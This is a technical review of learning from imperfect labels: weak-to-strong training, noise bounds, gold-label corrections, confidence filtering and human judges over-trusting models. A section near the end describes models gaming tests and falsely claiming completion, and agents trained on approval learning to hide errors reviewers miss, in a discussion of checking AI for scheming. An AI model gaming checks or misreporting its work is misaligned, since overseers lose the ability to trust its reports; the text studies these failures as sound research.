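Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analyse a student that learns its own features. Their artificial data resemble images made of three patches, two with a signal about the label and one with only noise. Some signals are easy to learn and others are hard. The weak model is linear and can only guess when an example has nothing but hard signals. The student is a small two-layer network that could classify every example correctly.

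When weakly labelled data were plentiful, the student corrected the weak labels early in training and reached almost zero test error while still disagreeing with many of them. The researchers prove this part. In their experiments, they kept training until the student fitted every weak label, and its test error rose back to about the weak model's level. The same student can therefore filter out an error or copy it, depending on when training stops, and no search before training can reveal which. With less data, a student that fits every label can generalise well or badly, depending on how much data it has.

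Burns and colleagues saw similar behaviour in real language models. Students they fine-tuned on language tasks came to overfit the weak labels, so the researchers stopped training early, using the students' agreement with the weak labels on held-out examples to decide when to stop.

The most direct check is to train the student and test it on the gold sample, which must stay out of its training data. In the labelling job, a student that copied the sarcasm errors would repeat about 80 of the supervisor's 100 mistakes and add about 20 new ones, on the sarcastic messages the supervisor got right. Its total would still be about 100, so comparing error rates alone would not reveal the difference. The team should count the mistakes the two share and read the new ones.

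Training a large student to see which errors it copies can be expensive. A cheaper trial is to keep the student's representation fixed and train only a linear classifier on the weak labels. Burns and colleagues found that this gave the same broad pattern of results as fine-tuning and was much faster. But the trial can miss errors that the student would copy only after fine-tuning, so the team should still test the finished student.

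### Blind spots in the supervisor

Some of the errors the student copies occur because the supervisor lacks an ability. For example, a supervisor that takes sarcastic praise literally labels it the same way as sincere praise. A student trained on those labels learns to ignore sarcasm, even if it could have used it to identify complaints.

In *What Makes a Strong Model?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove how much this harms the student in a linear model. The harm depends on the part of the correct answer that the student's features can express and the supervisor's can't. If there is no such part, a student trained on the best possible supervisor of this kind does as well as one trained on correct labels. Otherwise it does worse by an amount proportional to the average square of that part, and no amount of weakly labelled data reduces this gap. In Li and Cai's terms, the supervisor's error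 includes the missing part with its sign reversed, and the student transmits whatever its features can express.

Wu and colleagues also follow the student as it trains on one example at a time. The student first learns the directions in which its features vary most. It copies the supervisor's errors one for one in the directions it has already learned, while errors in the directions it hasn't reached barely affect it. Longer training therefore helps the student capture more of the correct answer but also makes it copy more of the supervisor's noise. In their simulations, the student's error was lowest partway through training and then rose.

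In another simulation, a student learned from 500,000 examples labelled by its supervisor, a stronger model. The student's error fell to about the supervisor's level but no lower. This was better than learning directly from 2,000 original labels, because the supervisor's labels were good.

The experiments with real networks trained them to estimate age from photographs of faces. When a small network supervised a larger one, most of what the larger network learned lay in a few directions of its representation. This supports the assumption, needed for the paper's proof of weak-to-strong improvement, that such tasks are simple for a strong model. The proof also assumes that the supervisor has no blind spots, and these experiments don't measure the loss from one. The blind-spot result is proved for linear models, but the size of the effect in a fine-tuned language model is unknown.

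### Misleading cues and the mix of unlabelled data

A supervisor can also rely on a misleading cue, as the collapsed-lung models did with chest drains. It then makes most of its errors on the minority of examples where the cue is wrong. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied how the student's result depends on the size of this minority, both in the correctly labelled data that trained the supervisor and in the unlabelled data that the supervisor labels for the student.

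Their theory again uses linear models. When the supervisor and the student represent the minority in unrelated ways, the cue's harm to the student grows with the square of the difference between the minority's share of the supervisor's training data and its share of the unlabelled data. The harm disappears when the shares are equal. For example, if the minority makes up 40% of the supervisor's training data, 10% of the unlabelled data and half of the test data, the student's harm depends on the gap of 0.3 between the first two shares. The supervisor's harm depends on the gap of 0.1 between its training data and the test data, so the student's harm is nine times as large. If the two groups are different enough, the student ends up worse than its supervisor, even with unlimited unlabelled data.

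The researchers tested this on four sets of images in which background, age or setting was a misleading cue. In the original training data, the minority made up 0% to 5% of the examples. They paired five pretrained image models as supervisors and students, and trained only the final classifier of each. They trained one group of supervisors on balanced data and the other on data with the original imbalance.

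The students of balanced supervisors improved more over their supervisors as the unlabelled data became more balanced. The students of biased supervisors consistently beat their supervisors when the unlabelled data had the same imbalance, but their advantage shrank as added minority examples brought the data up to an even split. Balancing the data is a standard remedy for this kind of bias when the labels are correct, but here it increased the share of examples with unreliable labels.

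If the team in the labelling job decided that sarcastic messages were too rare and sampled them until they made up half the training data, 41% of the weak labels would be wrong instead of 10%. Most labels would still be right. But if sarcastic messages made up more than about 61% of the data, most labels would be wrong, and a student that can't recognise sarcasm could learn the wrong answer for every message. A team that wants more examples of a rare kind should first estimate the supervisor's error rate on them.

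Liu and colleagues also tried a repair that doesn't require knowing which examples belong to the minority. After the first round of training, they retrained the student on the examples it was most confident about, using a loss that penalises confident disagreement with a weak label less heavily than the usual one. Accuracy improved in 67 of 70 combinations of models and data. The average relative gain ranged from 4% to 12% across the four data sets, and accuracy on the worst-affected group rose by 4% to 21% on the three data sets where they could define such a group.

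Both parts of the method contributed, but selecting confident examples mattered more when the supervisor was biased and the unlabelled data were balanced. In that setting, selection removed a larger share of the minority examples, which moved the training mix back towards the supervisor's own. The method therefore works partly by discarding the examples with the worst labels, which it can do only if the student is less confident on them. An ideal student that recognises sarcasm would be 80% confident in its wrong answers on sarcastic messages and nearly 98% confident in its right answers elsewhere, so the method could help. If the supervisor mislabelled every sarcastic message, the student would be as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, and selection would not remove them.

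## Correcting training when errors cannot be located

A team that can't tell which labels are wrong can't repair them slice by slice, but it can still choose whether to train the student on the weak labels as they are, the gold labels alone, or a combination of the two. Most of these options use gold labels because weak labels alone, however many there are, can't guarantee a good student.

### What weak labels alone cannot give

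A minimax bound describes how well the best method does on its hardest problem. The results here concern excess error, the student's error rate minus that of the best possible classifier.

Im and Grigas (2023) study yes/no labels from a supervisor whose error rate can differ from input to input in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*. For each input, they add the chance that the supervisor turns a correct "yes" into "no" to the chance that it turns a correct "no" into "yes". This sum is at most ρ for every input. They prove that every method trained only on such labels has an excess error of at least ρ/16 on some problem, however many labels it gets.

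The proof constructs two situations that produce identical weak labels. For example, let ρ = 20%, and consider messages whose wording doesn't settle whether they are complaints. In the first situation, 56% of these messages are complaints, and the supervisor mislabels a tenth of the complaints. In the second, 44% are complaints, and it mislabels a tenth of the other messages. Half of the weak labels are "complaint" in both situations, but the better answer is "complaint" in the first and "not a complaint" in the second. The team can't tell which situation it is in, however many weak labels it collects.

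Im and Grigas also prove that plain training, which ignores the possibility of errors, is at most 3ρ worse than the same training on correct labels, apart from a term that vanishes as the data grows. The unavoidable error is therefore proportional to ρ, but the two bounds on it differ by a factor of 48. Because ρ is a maximum over inputs, not an average, it is at least 80% in the unencoded version of the labelling job, where the supervisor mislabels 80% of sarcastic messages. The lower bound is then 5%, and the upper bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Both theorems require ρ to be below 1, which excludes messages that the supervisor always gets wrong.

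In *Label Noise*, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) define the relative signal strength of an input, which measures how clearly the noisy labels indicate the right answer compared with the correct labels. If a yes/no question has a definite answer, the strength is 1 minus twice the supervisor's error rate, or zero if that is negative. It is 0.8 where the supervisor is wrong 10% of the time, 0.02 where it is wrong 49% of the time, and zero where it is wrong at least half the time.

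Let κ be a chosen level of strength and ε the largest share of inputs that may fall at or below it. With *K* possible labels and *n* noisy examples, every method has, on some problem, an excess error of at least

(*K* − 1)ε / *K* + a term proportional to (1/κ) × √(1/*n*).

In the unencoded version, the 10,000 sarcastic messages have zero strength for a student that recognises sarcasm, so ε = 10%. With two labels the first term is

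(2 − 1) × 10% / 2 = 5%,

or 5,000 messages in every 100,000. More weak labels shrink only the second term.

The 5% arises because the same weak labels fit a second possibility, in which the correct label of every sarcastic message is reversed and the supervisor mislabels only 20% of them. Any answer a method gives to a sarcastic message is right in one case and wrong in the other. Averaged over the two cases, the method gets half of the 10,000 sarcastic messages wrong, so it gets at least 5,000 wrong in at least one case.

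The second term gives the effect of noise that doesn't mislead the student. To keep that term constant, *n* must grow in proportion to 1/κ². If 10% of labels are wrong at random, the strength is 0.8 everywhere, and the student needs about 1.6 times as many labels as it would without errors. If 49% are wrong at random, it needs 2,500 times as many.

### Why plain training is nearly optimal

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues prove that the excess error of plain training is at most ε plus a term that shrinks with more data. In the unencoded version this bound is 10%, the same as the error rate of an ideal student that recognises sarcasm.

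Knowing where the signal is missing accounts for the gap between 5% and 10%. A learner with that knowledge could guess at random on the sarcastic messages and follow the weak labels elsewhere, whereas plain training follows the labels everywhere. So no method can improve on plain training's worst-case guarantee by more than a factor of two for yes/no labels, or by more than about 11% for ten labels. This limit applies to automatic relabelling, noise-resistant losses and every other technique that uses only the weak labels. Such techniques can still work better on a particular data set, but the team would be relying on an assumption about the label errors.

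The guarantee depends on ε, which can differ greatly from the total error rate. With random errors, ε is zero for any κ below 0.8. In the diffuse version, the strength never falls below 0.6, so ε is zero for any κ below 0.6. All of these versions have the same 10,000 wrong labels. A worst-case floor computed from the total error would be too pessimistic when ε is zero. It could also be too optimistic, because a supervisor that mislabels 51% of a large group can have an ε nearly twice its error rate.

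### Assumptions that escape the bound

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) assumes that the error rate depends on the input but not on its correct label, and stays below one half everywhere. The best classifier is then the same for the noisy labels as for the correct ones. The noise can magnify a student's remaining excess error by a factor of at most 1/(1 − 2 × the highest error rate), which is about 1.7 for the diffuse version, where the highest rate is 20%.

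This workaround works only for decisions at a threshold of 50%. Suppose the team forwards messages that have at least a 90% chance of being complaints, and the supervisor mislabels 10% of messages of a certain kind. For those messages, the matching threshold in the noisy labels is 82%. The team has to know the error rate for that kind of message to find this threshold.

Another common assumption is that the error rate depends only on the correct label, so that the supervisor misses the same share of every kind of complaint. If the team knows the two error rates, it can adjust for them. *Bayes Classifier Cannot Be Learned from Noisy Responses with Unknown Noise Rates* (Bakshi and Maity, 2023) shows that the team usually needs to know them. Suppose that 30% of messages are complaints, that the supervisor labels 24% as complaints, and that every kind of message is somewhat ambiguous. The supervisor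 might miss 20% of complaints and make no other mistakes, or it might miss half of them and mislabel 13% of the other messages. Under the first explanation, a kind of message consists mostly of complaints if the supervisor labels more than 40% of it as complaints. Under the second, the threshold is 31%, so the team can't tell whether a kind with 35% consists mostly of complaints.

The exception is a yes/no problem with equally common answers. A group that is half complaints then has the same mix of correct labels as the whole data set, so the right cutoff is the overall share of weak "complaint" labels, whatever the error rates are. In a simulation of this case, a method that reweights the two labels matched a classifier trained on correct labels after about 2,500 examples. When one answer made up 35% of the data, a gap remained. Bakshi and Maity add that the team can't verify from noisy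 labels that the answers are equally common.

Anchor points, which are inputs whose answers are certain, also help when errors depend only on the correct label. The supervisor's error rate on them then applies to all other inputs. But Im and Grigas prove that their lower bound still holds with anchor points when the error rate also varies between inputs, because the supervisor's accuracy on easy messages then gives no information about its accuracy on sarcastic ones.

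A few gold labels would resolve the ambiguity if the team knew which messages to label. In the unencoded version, gold labels for eleven randomly chosen sarcastic messages would have about a 99% chance of showing that most of their weak labels are wrong, and the team could then reverse the weak labels on the remaining sarcastic messages. But nobody has identified sarcasm as the cause.

### Training on the weak labels as they are

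Plain training suits random and diffuse errors, and it leaves every gold label free for testing the student. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10N, a set of small photographs that human annotators sorted into ten categories. In the noisiest version, 40% of the labels were wrong. They trained one classifier on the correct labels and another on the noisy ones. From the two classifiers' probabilities, they conjectured that the noisy labels favoured the wrong category for at most 4% of photographs.

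The student was a linear classifier on features from DINOv2, a network trained on unlabelled images. With the noisiest labels it reached 95.7% accuracy, close to the 96.3% of the best specialised method on the benchmark's leaderboard. It beat the specialised methods on the four cleaner versions. On a version with 100 categories it reached 83.2%, against 73.8% for the best of them. The comparison also reflects the quality of DINOv2's features, which the specialised methods didn't have.

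Plain training did worse when the noisy labels could change the whole network. A ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, lost accuracy as the noise increased. Freezing the representation and training only a small classifier on the weak labels is therefore safer than fine-tuning everything, though the student loses any gains from fine-tuning.

The team can detect failure with a learning curve by training students on 25,000, 50,000 and 100,000 weak labels and measuring each on the gold sample. If the error levels off and the remaining mistakes mostly repeat the supervisor's, the student is copying the supervisor, and more weak labels will not help.

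### Training on the gold labels alone

Gold labels chosen at random contain no supervisor bias, so a student trained only on them approaches the best classifier it can represent as their number grows. *Doubly Robust Self-Training* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the safe choice that wastes whatever is useful in the weak labels. Training on fewer labels is also less precise, because statistical error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. The error from 1,000 gold labels would be about ten times as large as from 100,000 correct labels.

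The bias in the weak labels does not shrink with more data, so training on gold labels gives better results once there are enough of them. For the tissue images studied by Xu, James and Ryu, this took about 100 expert labels. The number would be higher for a harder task or a more accurate supervisor.

A team can look for the crossing point with cross-validation. It splits the 1,000 gold labels into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, rotating the parts until each has been the test set. If the error is still falling clearly between 400 and 800 training labels, the gold set is too small to use on its own. If the student trained on gold labels already has a lower error than one trained on the weak labels, the weak labels are making the student worse.

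### Removing the average bias with random gold labels

The simplest way to mix weak and gold labels is to use the gold label wherever one exists. In the labelling job this changes 1% of the training data, so the student still learns almost entirely from the supervisor. It is better to use the gold labels to estimate the weak labels' average error and subtract it.

Suppose the team wants to know what share of the 100,000 messages are complaints. The true share is 30%, but the supervisor misses 8,000 complaints and wrongly labels 2,000 other messages as complaints, so its labels give 24%. Code "complaint" as 1 and anything else as 0, and let *w* be a weak label and *y* a gold label. The corrected estimate is

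(average of *w* over all messages) − (average of *w* − *y* over the gold sample).

Among the 1,000 gold labels, the team would expect to find 80 missed complaints and 20 false ones. The average of *w* − *y* is then (20 − 80)/1,000, or −6 points, and the estimate is

24% − (−6%) = 30%.

| Method | Expected estimate | Typical distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Weak labels alone | 24% | 6 points, always too low |
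| Weak labels, with 1,000 replaced by gold | 24.1% | 5.9 points, always too low |
| Gold labels alone | 30% | 1.4 points, in either direction |
| Weak labels corrected with gold | 30% | 1.0 point, in either direction |

The correction makes the 1,000 gold labels as informative as about 2,200 would be on their own, because the team has to estimate only the supervisor's errors, which vary less than the labels themselves. Zhu, Ding and colleagues call the estimator doubly robust and note that it is the one used in prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023 to construct confidence intervals from a few trusted labels and many model predictions. If the weak labels are accurate, the estimate is nearly as precise as if every label were gold, and if they are poor, it is still right on average.

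The corrected estimate can still be less precise than one from the gold labels alone. Suppose only 5% of messages are complaints, and the supervisor misses 2,000 of the 5,000 complaints and wrongly flags 8,000 other messages. The corrected estimate is then typically off by 1.0 point, compared with 0.7 for the gold labels alone. The team can fix this by multiplying both averages of *w* by a weight λ between 0 and 1, which keeps the estimate right on average. A weight of 0 ignores the supervisor, and a weight of 1 gives the full correction. The most precise weight is close to the covariance of *w* and *y* divided by the variance of *w*, both of which the team can estimate from the gold sample. Here it is about 0.25, which reduces the typical error to 0.64 points.

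Like an estimate of the error rate, the method requires a gold sample that is random or correctly weighted and that the supervisor has not learned from. A quick check is to compare the weak labels' average on the gold messages with their average overall. In the example, the average on the gold messages should be within about 3 points of 24%, and a larger gap suggests that the gold sample isn't representative.

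Social scientists who annotate text with language models face the same problem, because they usually want a statistic rather than a list of labels. *Large Language Model Hacking* reports that a random sample of human annotations, used alone, misses real findings. Adding corrected weak labels could recover some of these findings by making the estimates more precise.

Each statistic needs its own correction. In the toxicity study by Yue and Vance, matching the number of comments that two models flagged did not remove the false trend from Claude Haiku's labels. In the labelling job, correcting the complaint rate separately for ten topics leaves about 100 gold labels per topic, so the typical error grows from 1 point to about 3.

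### Correcting an average without correcting the items

The corrected estimate is about 30,000 complaints, but it doesn't show which messages they are. The 1,000 gold labels correct the 100 wrong labels among the messages they cover, so 9,900 of the original 10,000 errors remain. Of the 8,000 missed complaints, 7,920 are still labeled "not a complaint".

Changing labels to match the corrected average can make them worse. Knowing that the supervisor undercounts complaints by about 6,000, the team might pick 6,000 messages at random from the 76,000 with the weak label "not a complaint" and relabel them. Only about 630 of these would really be complaints. The other 5,370 would become new errors, and the total would rise from 10,000 to about 14,700, even though exactly 30% of the labels would now be "complaint".

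The corrected average is therefore enough to report how many customers complain or to forecast staffing needs, but a team that has to answer each complaint needs correct labels for individual messages. A student falls between these two uses because it learns from averages over the messages it can group together, then has to answer each message.

### Training a student with the same correction

Zhu, Ding and colleagues apply the correction to the training loss. For *N* messages, *n* of them with gold labels, the student minimises

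(1/*N*) Σ over all messages of loss(*x*, *w*) − (1/*n*) Σ over gold messages of loss(*x*, *w*) + (1/*n*) Σ over gold messages of loss(*x*, *y*).

The first sum is ordinary training on weak labels. The other two cancel where the gold and weak labels agree. Where the labels differ, these two sums push the student away from the weak label and towards the gold one. When *N* = 100,000 and *n* = 1,000, they do so with 100 times the weight of an ordinary example, so each of the 100 known errors represents 100 of the errors that the team would find if it had gold labels for everything. Simple mixing weights all three sums by 1/*N*, so each known error represents only itself.

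They prove that, for a student with *d* parameters, the gradient of the corrected loss at the best parameters shrinks at least as fast as √(*d*/*n*), and as fast as √(*d*/*N*) if the weak labels are perfect. With simple mixing, the gradient can stay above a fixed value however much data there is, in which case the student converges to the wrong parameters. *Context-Aware Doubly-Robust Semi-Supervised Learning* (2025) gives the same result in terms of the loss, showing that the corrected loss equals the loss on correct labels on average.

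The correction's effect on individual answers depends on what the student can distinguish. Suppose every sarcastic message is a complaint, but the supervisor labels only 20% of them "complaint". The gold sample contains about 100 sarcastic messages, and the supervisor missed about 80 of them. If the student recognises sarcasm, the correction raises its estimate for these messages by about 80 points, and it learns that nearly all of them are complaints. It then gets about 8,000 messages right that the supervisor got wrong, without anyone on the team having to think of sarcasm. If the student can't recognise sarcasm, the correction only raises its estimate for messages in general by about 6 points, which changes few of its answers.

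The loss therefore corrects the transmitted part of the error, one feature at a time. As with a search in the student's features, a thousand gold labels can cover only a few dozen directions. The diffuse version needs no such correction for yes/no answers. Correction would improve the student's probabilities, but the correction for each property would be hard to tell from chance.

A large student can also exploit the formula. With the usual log loss, the subtracted sum lowers the total loss without limit as the student's probability for a known wrong label approaches zero. A student that memorises the 100 mislabelled gold messages can therefore keep lowering its loss without learning anything about the other 99,000. The warning sign is a training loss that falls below zero while the error on held-out gold labels rises. Training only a small classifier on fixed features or stopping early reduces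 the risk.

Zhu, Ding and colleagues report that the corrected loss beat ordinary mixing on ImageNet photographs and on detecting objects in driving scenes. *Context-Aware Doubly-Robust Semi-Supervised Learning* points out that the standard methods, including this one, ignore the context an input comes from. If a supervisor is much worse in one setting than in another, a single correction is too small for the first and too large for the second. A team that knows the settings can correct each separately if it has enough gold labels in each.

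### Learning from gold labels when to trust the supervisor

The corrected loss keeps every weak label. Filtering keeps only those that look reliable. The trust functions of Uzunoğlu and colleagues, mentioned earlier for the accuracy of the labels they kept, learn this from examples with known answers. The method has four steps:

1. Run the weak model on labelled examples, record its activations at the last token of its output, and mark each output as right or wrong.
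2. Train a small network to predict from the activations whether the output is right.
3. Run the weak model on the unlabelled data and score each output with the small network.
4. Train the student on the outputs with the highest scores.

The researchers compared students trained on three equally large sets of labels: the highest-scoring labels, random weak labels, and correct labels. The table gives test accuracy in percent for some of the largest students.

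| Task | Supervisor and student | No training | Random weak labels | Filtered weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | OLMo2, 1B to 13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Knowledge questions | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Competition mathematics | Qwen3, 1.7B to 8B | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | 0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
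| Chess puzzles | OLMo2, 1B to 13B | 0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

Filtering nearly always beat random selection, but by less than a point in the mathematics row. It closed the gap to correct labels in most of the knowledge tests but left a large gap for OLMo2 on chess. The comparison with correct labels also makes the method look slightly better than it should, because a team with correct labels for the whole pool could train on all of them.

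The filter favoured easier chess puzzles, which explains part of the 4B student's gain. When the researchers chose random weak labels with the same mix of difficulty, that student improved from 27.0% to 29.7%, compared with 35.4% with the filter. A 14B student got slightly worse with the random labels, so easier puzzles don't explain the filter's advantage there. The data set counted 5% of the chess moves that the filter kept as wrong. When the researchers replaced these with the official answers, the students did slightly worse. A chess engine rated many of the replaced moves as better than the official ones, so some of the apparent errors lay in the official answers.

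The small network needs many labelled examples. On chess, the probability that it ranked a right move above a wrong one was 0.76 with 100 examples, 0.84 with 1,000 and 0.96 with 50,000, where guessing gives 0.5. For the knowledge questions, the researchers trained it on a different benchmark with about 100,000 labelled questions, and its score on the target benchmarks averaged 0.92 for the Qwen3 supervisor. This suggests that a team can use labels from a similar task. But a network trained on chess scored only 0.56 on knowledge questions.

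A team also has to decide how many labels to keep. For the knowledge tests, the researchers kept as many labels as there were correct weak labels in the pool, up to 2,000, but counting these requires labels that a real team lacks. For real use, they propose choosing a score cutoff with a small gold set from the target data. The team estimates the error rate among the weak labels above a given score and adds a safety margin of √(ln(1/δ)/(2*m*)), where *m* is the number of gold labels above that score and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. It then chooses the lowest score for which the total stays under a limit. In the researchers' test, a limit of 10% kept 16% of the pool, and the true error rate stayed below the limit.

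This margin is large in the labelling job. Suppose the team trains the network on 500 gold labels and keeps the other 500 for setting the cutoff. Even if the network learned to remove every sarcastic message, about 450 of the second 500 would remain, with an error rate of 2.2%. At 95% confidence the margin is 5.8 points, so the team could claim only that fewer than 8% of the kept labels are wrong. A bound designed for low error rates would give a smaller margin, but trying many cutoffs on the same gold labels weakens the guarantee, as the researchers acknowledge.

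Filtering works only if something in the supervisor's activations predicts its errors, so it can't remove random errors. In the diffuse version, a perfect predictor could keep the 38% of messages with four or fewer of the ten properties, but 6.7% of their labels would still be wrong. In the unencoded version, it could remove nearly all the harm, provided the supervisor represents sarcasm internally while misreading it. Otherwise the wrong labels get high scores. The team can't use the method with human annotators, sets of rules, or models it can reach only through an API.

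Two checks show whether a filter is working. First, the kept labels should have a clearly lower error rate than the weak labels overall, measured on gold labels that the small network has not seen. Second, the student should outperform one trained on the same number of randomly chosen weak labels. Both students should be tested on a random gold sample that includes the kinds of message the filter removed, because a student tested only on messages like those it trained on can score very well and still fail on all the sarcastic ones.

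## Errors placed where checks are weakest

Filters, corrected losses and slice searches all learn from errors the team has already seen, so they work poorly on errors placed adversarially, where checks are weakest. A person may place these errors on purpose. They may also arise when training rewards a model whenever a judge approves its work, because this tends to remove only the mistakes the judge notices.

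A dishonest annotator can plant errors that resemble the supervisor's ordinary mistakes, so the planted errors need not form a cluster of their own. A random audit still gives the right total error. Errors that come from training against a judge are harder to catch if the same judge supplies the audit's gold labels, because the judge will make the same mistakes on the randomly drawn messages.

### Mistakes that survive approval

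Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, of which 80 contain an obvious mistake and 20 a subtle one. A judge catches 90% of the obvious mistakes and 10% of the subtle ones, and approves every correct answer. Training then keeps only the kinds of answer the judge approved. The table shows the mistakes over two rounds, assuming the judge catches them at the same rates each time.

| | Obvious mistakes | Subtle mistakes | Total | Number the judge would find |
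|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 100 | 74 |
| After one round | 8 | 18 | 26 | 9 |
| After two rounds | 0.8 | 16.2 | 17 | 2.3 |

Training cut the model's mistakes by a factor of about 6, but it cut the mistakes the judge would find by a factor of about 32, so the judge would overstate the improvement. Real training can do worse, because it also changes what the model writes. If a convincing wrong answer wins approval more often than an honest "I don't know", subtle mistakes will become more common.

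Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, apply this reasoning to a plan for making very capable AI safe. Under the plan, AI agents gradually take over alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. The agents and human researchers together estimate the probability that the next model is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden objective. The researchers, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), set aside the possibility that the agents sabotage the work. They argue that the estimate could still be badly wrong, for these reasons:

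1. Some of the research has no clear criteria for success, and human judgement of it is systematically flawed. An example is deciding how much an experiment on a small test model reveals about a much larger one.
2. Agents trained on human approval of such work will learn to produce work that looks correct to people.
3. The errors that remain will therefore be mostly those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.
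4. In most fields, later experiments expose such errors. Physicists gave up the aether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, after experiments contradicted it. In alignment, an overoptimistic estimate could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

They add that agents may make mistakes that no person would make and that reviewers therefore don't look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test to the model being tested.

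Errors can also go unnoticed when people combine results. Suppose ten papers all conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If they all depend on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all are wrong if it is false, the chance is at least 5%. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents that share weights and training data to produce more of these hidden connections than human researchers do.

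Only part of this argument rests on measurements. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task in 29% of samples. These figures show that models make such errors on hard tasks, but they can't show that the surviving errors are the ones reviewers miss, because they count only detected errors. The researchers acknowledge that many current errors are relatively easy to catch.

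The third step depends on the judge missing some kinds of error more often than others. If the judge in the table caught 74% of both kinds, training would reduce them equally, and the remaining errors would be no harder to find than the original ones. Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments that could measure the effect. In one, a team prompts an agent to hide errors in a set of research papers, and a second team uses other agents to help find the errors.

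The same thing could happen in the labelling job. If the team trains the small model on the approval of a reviewer who misreads sarcasm, the model will learn to misread it too. That reviewer's gold labels would agree with the model on nearly all the sarcastic messages, so the team would need gold labels from someone else to find these errors.

### Judges who know that the model is usually right

A judge can also miss errors because they trust the model. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested this with 192 people recruited online. Each person answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave a probability for each answer without help, then questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and gave a final probability. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's direct answer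 was right on exactly three of the four.

The participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better by always accepting its direct answer. They were right in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's direct answer was wrong, but they gave the wrong answer in about 100 cases where it was right. In 20 of the 72, the model switched to the correct answer during the conversation, so these were not successful checks. In 40 others, the participants caught the model contradicting itself or pieced together the right answer from its replies.

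Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. The arguments didn't significantly change overall accuracy (73%, versus 69% without them). They did help when the model's direct answer was wrong, but that comparison was unplanned. A promised bonus for good questioning had no significant effect.

The second experiment, which Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) made the centre of the published version, gave the judges much more time. The researchers recruited 106 freelancers in the UK, who each answered 48 questions on similar topics over several weeks. For each question, the participants went through four steps:

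1. Give a probability for each answer.
2. Read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and revise the probability.
3. Research the question online for about 20 minutes without using generative AI.
4. Give a final probability.

GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions. Half of the participants also received six questions from GPT-4 meant to help them check its answer.

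The group with the list was right 73% of the time and the group without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. Neither group did better than it would have by accepting every answer. In both groups, confidence in GPT-4's answers rose after the research, though less for wrong answers than for right ones. Many participants said they had found nothing to contradict the model and took this as a sign that it was right. When GPT-4 got a question wrong, experts judged only 39% of its suggested research questions likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer.

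Some of this extra confidence may have been reasonable, because someone who knows that the model is usually right and looks for a contradiction without finding one has a little more reason to believe it. The mistake is to treat a weak search as strong evidence. The experiment had no group that researched the questions without seeing the model's answer, so we can't tell from it how many errors came from seeing the answer rather than from the difficulty of the questions. The researchers caution that stronger methods or expert judges might do better.

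In an earlier, more encouraging experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people and a model together did better than either alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its transcripts and found that on factual questions, participants who were right had sent the model fewer messages than those who were wrong. They suggest that people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. That strategy stops helping once the model knows everything the person knows. The pattern is only suggestive, because harder questions probably led to longer conversations.

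UK AISI's research agenda on *Cognitive Science* lists several possible remedies as open questions, including giving more weight to confident judges, pooling judges' answers and letting judges discuss a question before answering. The second experiment suggests confidence would be an imperfect guide, because it also rose for wrong answers.

A labelling team should not show experts the weak label before they supply the gold label. If seeing it led them to accept four in ten of the supervisor's errors, the team would find about 60 errors instead of 100 in the sample of 1,000 messages. It would then estimate the error rate at 6% instead of 10%, however carefully it had drawn the sample.

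### What a few verified labels can guarantee

When labels come from many sources, some of the sources may be hostile. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) defines the semi-verified model for this situation. The learner has a large set of data points, of which a fraction α are drawn independently from the target distribution. The others can be anything, including points that an adversary chose to mislead the learner. The learner also has a few verified points from the target distribution, which serve the same purpose as gold labels.

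Without any assumption about the large set, an adversary could have supplied every point in it, and the learner would have to rely on the verified points alone. The guarantees therefore need a minimum value for α.

Knowing α isn't enough to identify the honest points. Suppose each annotator labels 1,000 messages drawn at random, and half of the annotators report that about 30% are complaints while the other half report about 10%. If α is one half, either group could be the honest one, so there are two plausible answers, and a few verified messages can decide between them. In general, the learner makes a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. The number of verified points needed to choose among *m* candidates grows only with the logarithm of *m*.

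The list can be short because hostile points that resemble the real ones can shift the answer only a little, while those that shift it a lot look different enough for the learner to separate them. More data does not remove the small shift. When the learner estimates an average and α is at most one half, the guaranteed error is roughly σ/√α, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, where σ measures how much the real points vary. In the example, honest annotators' reports vary by about 1.4 percentage points, so the formula gives about 2 percentage points.

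Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, show that the reliable fraction can be very small. They consider *n* items with yes/no answers and a large number of workers, who each label *r* items chosen at random. Reliable workers make up a fraction α, and they get each item wrong independently with probability at most *p*. The other workers can answer in any way, and can even coordinate. The learner also sees the correct answers for a random set of items. It can recover nearly all the answers if

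α > 1/(2 − 2*p*)^*r*,

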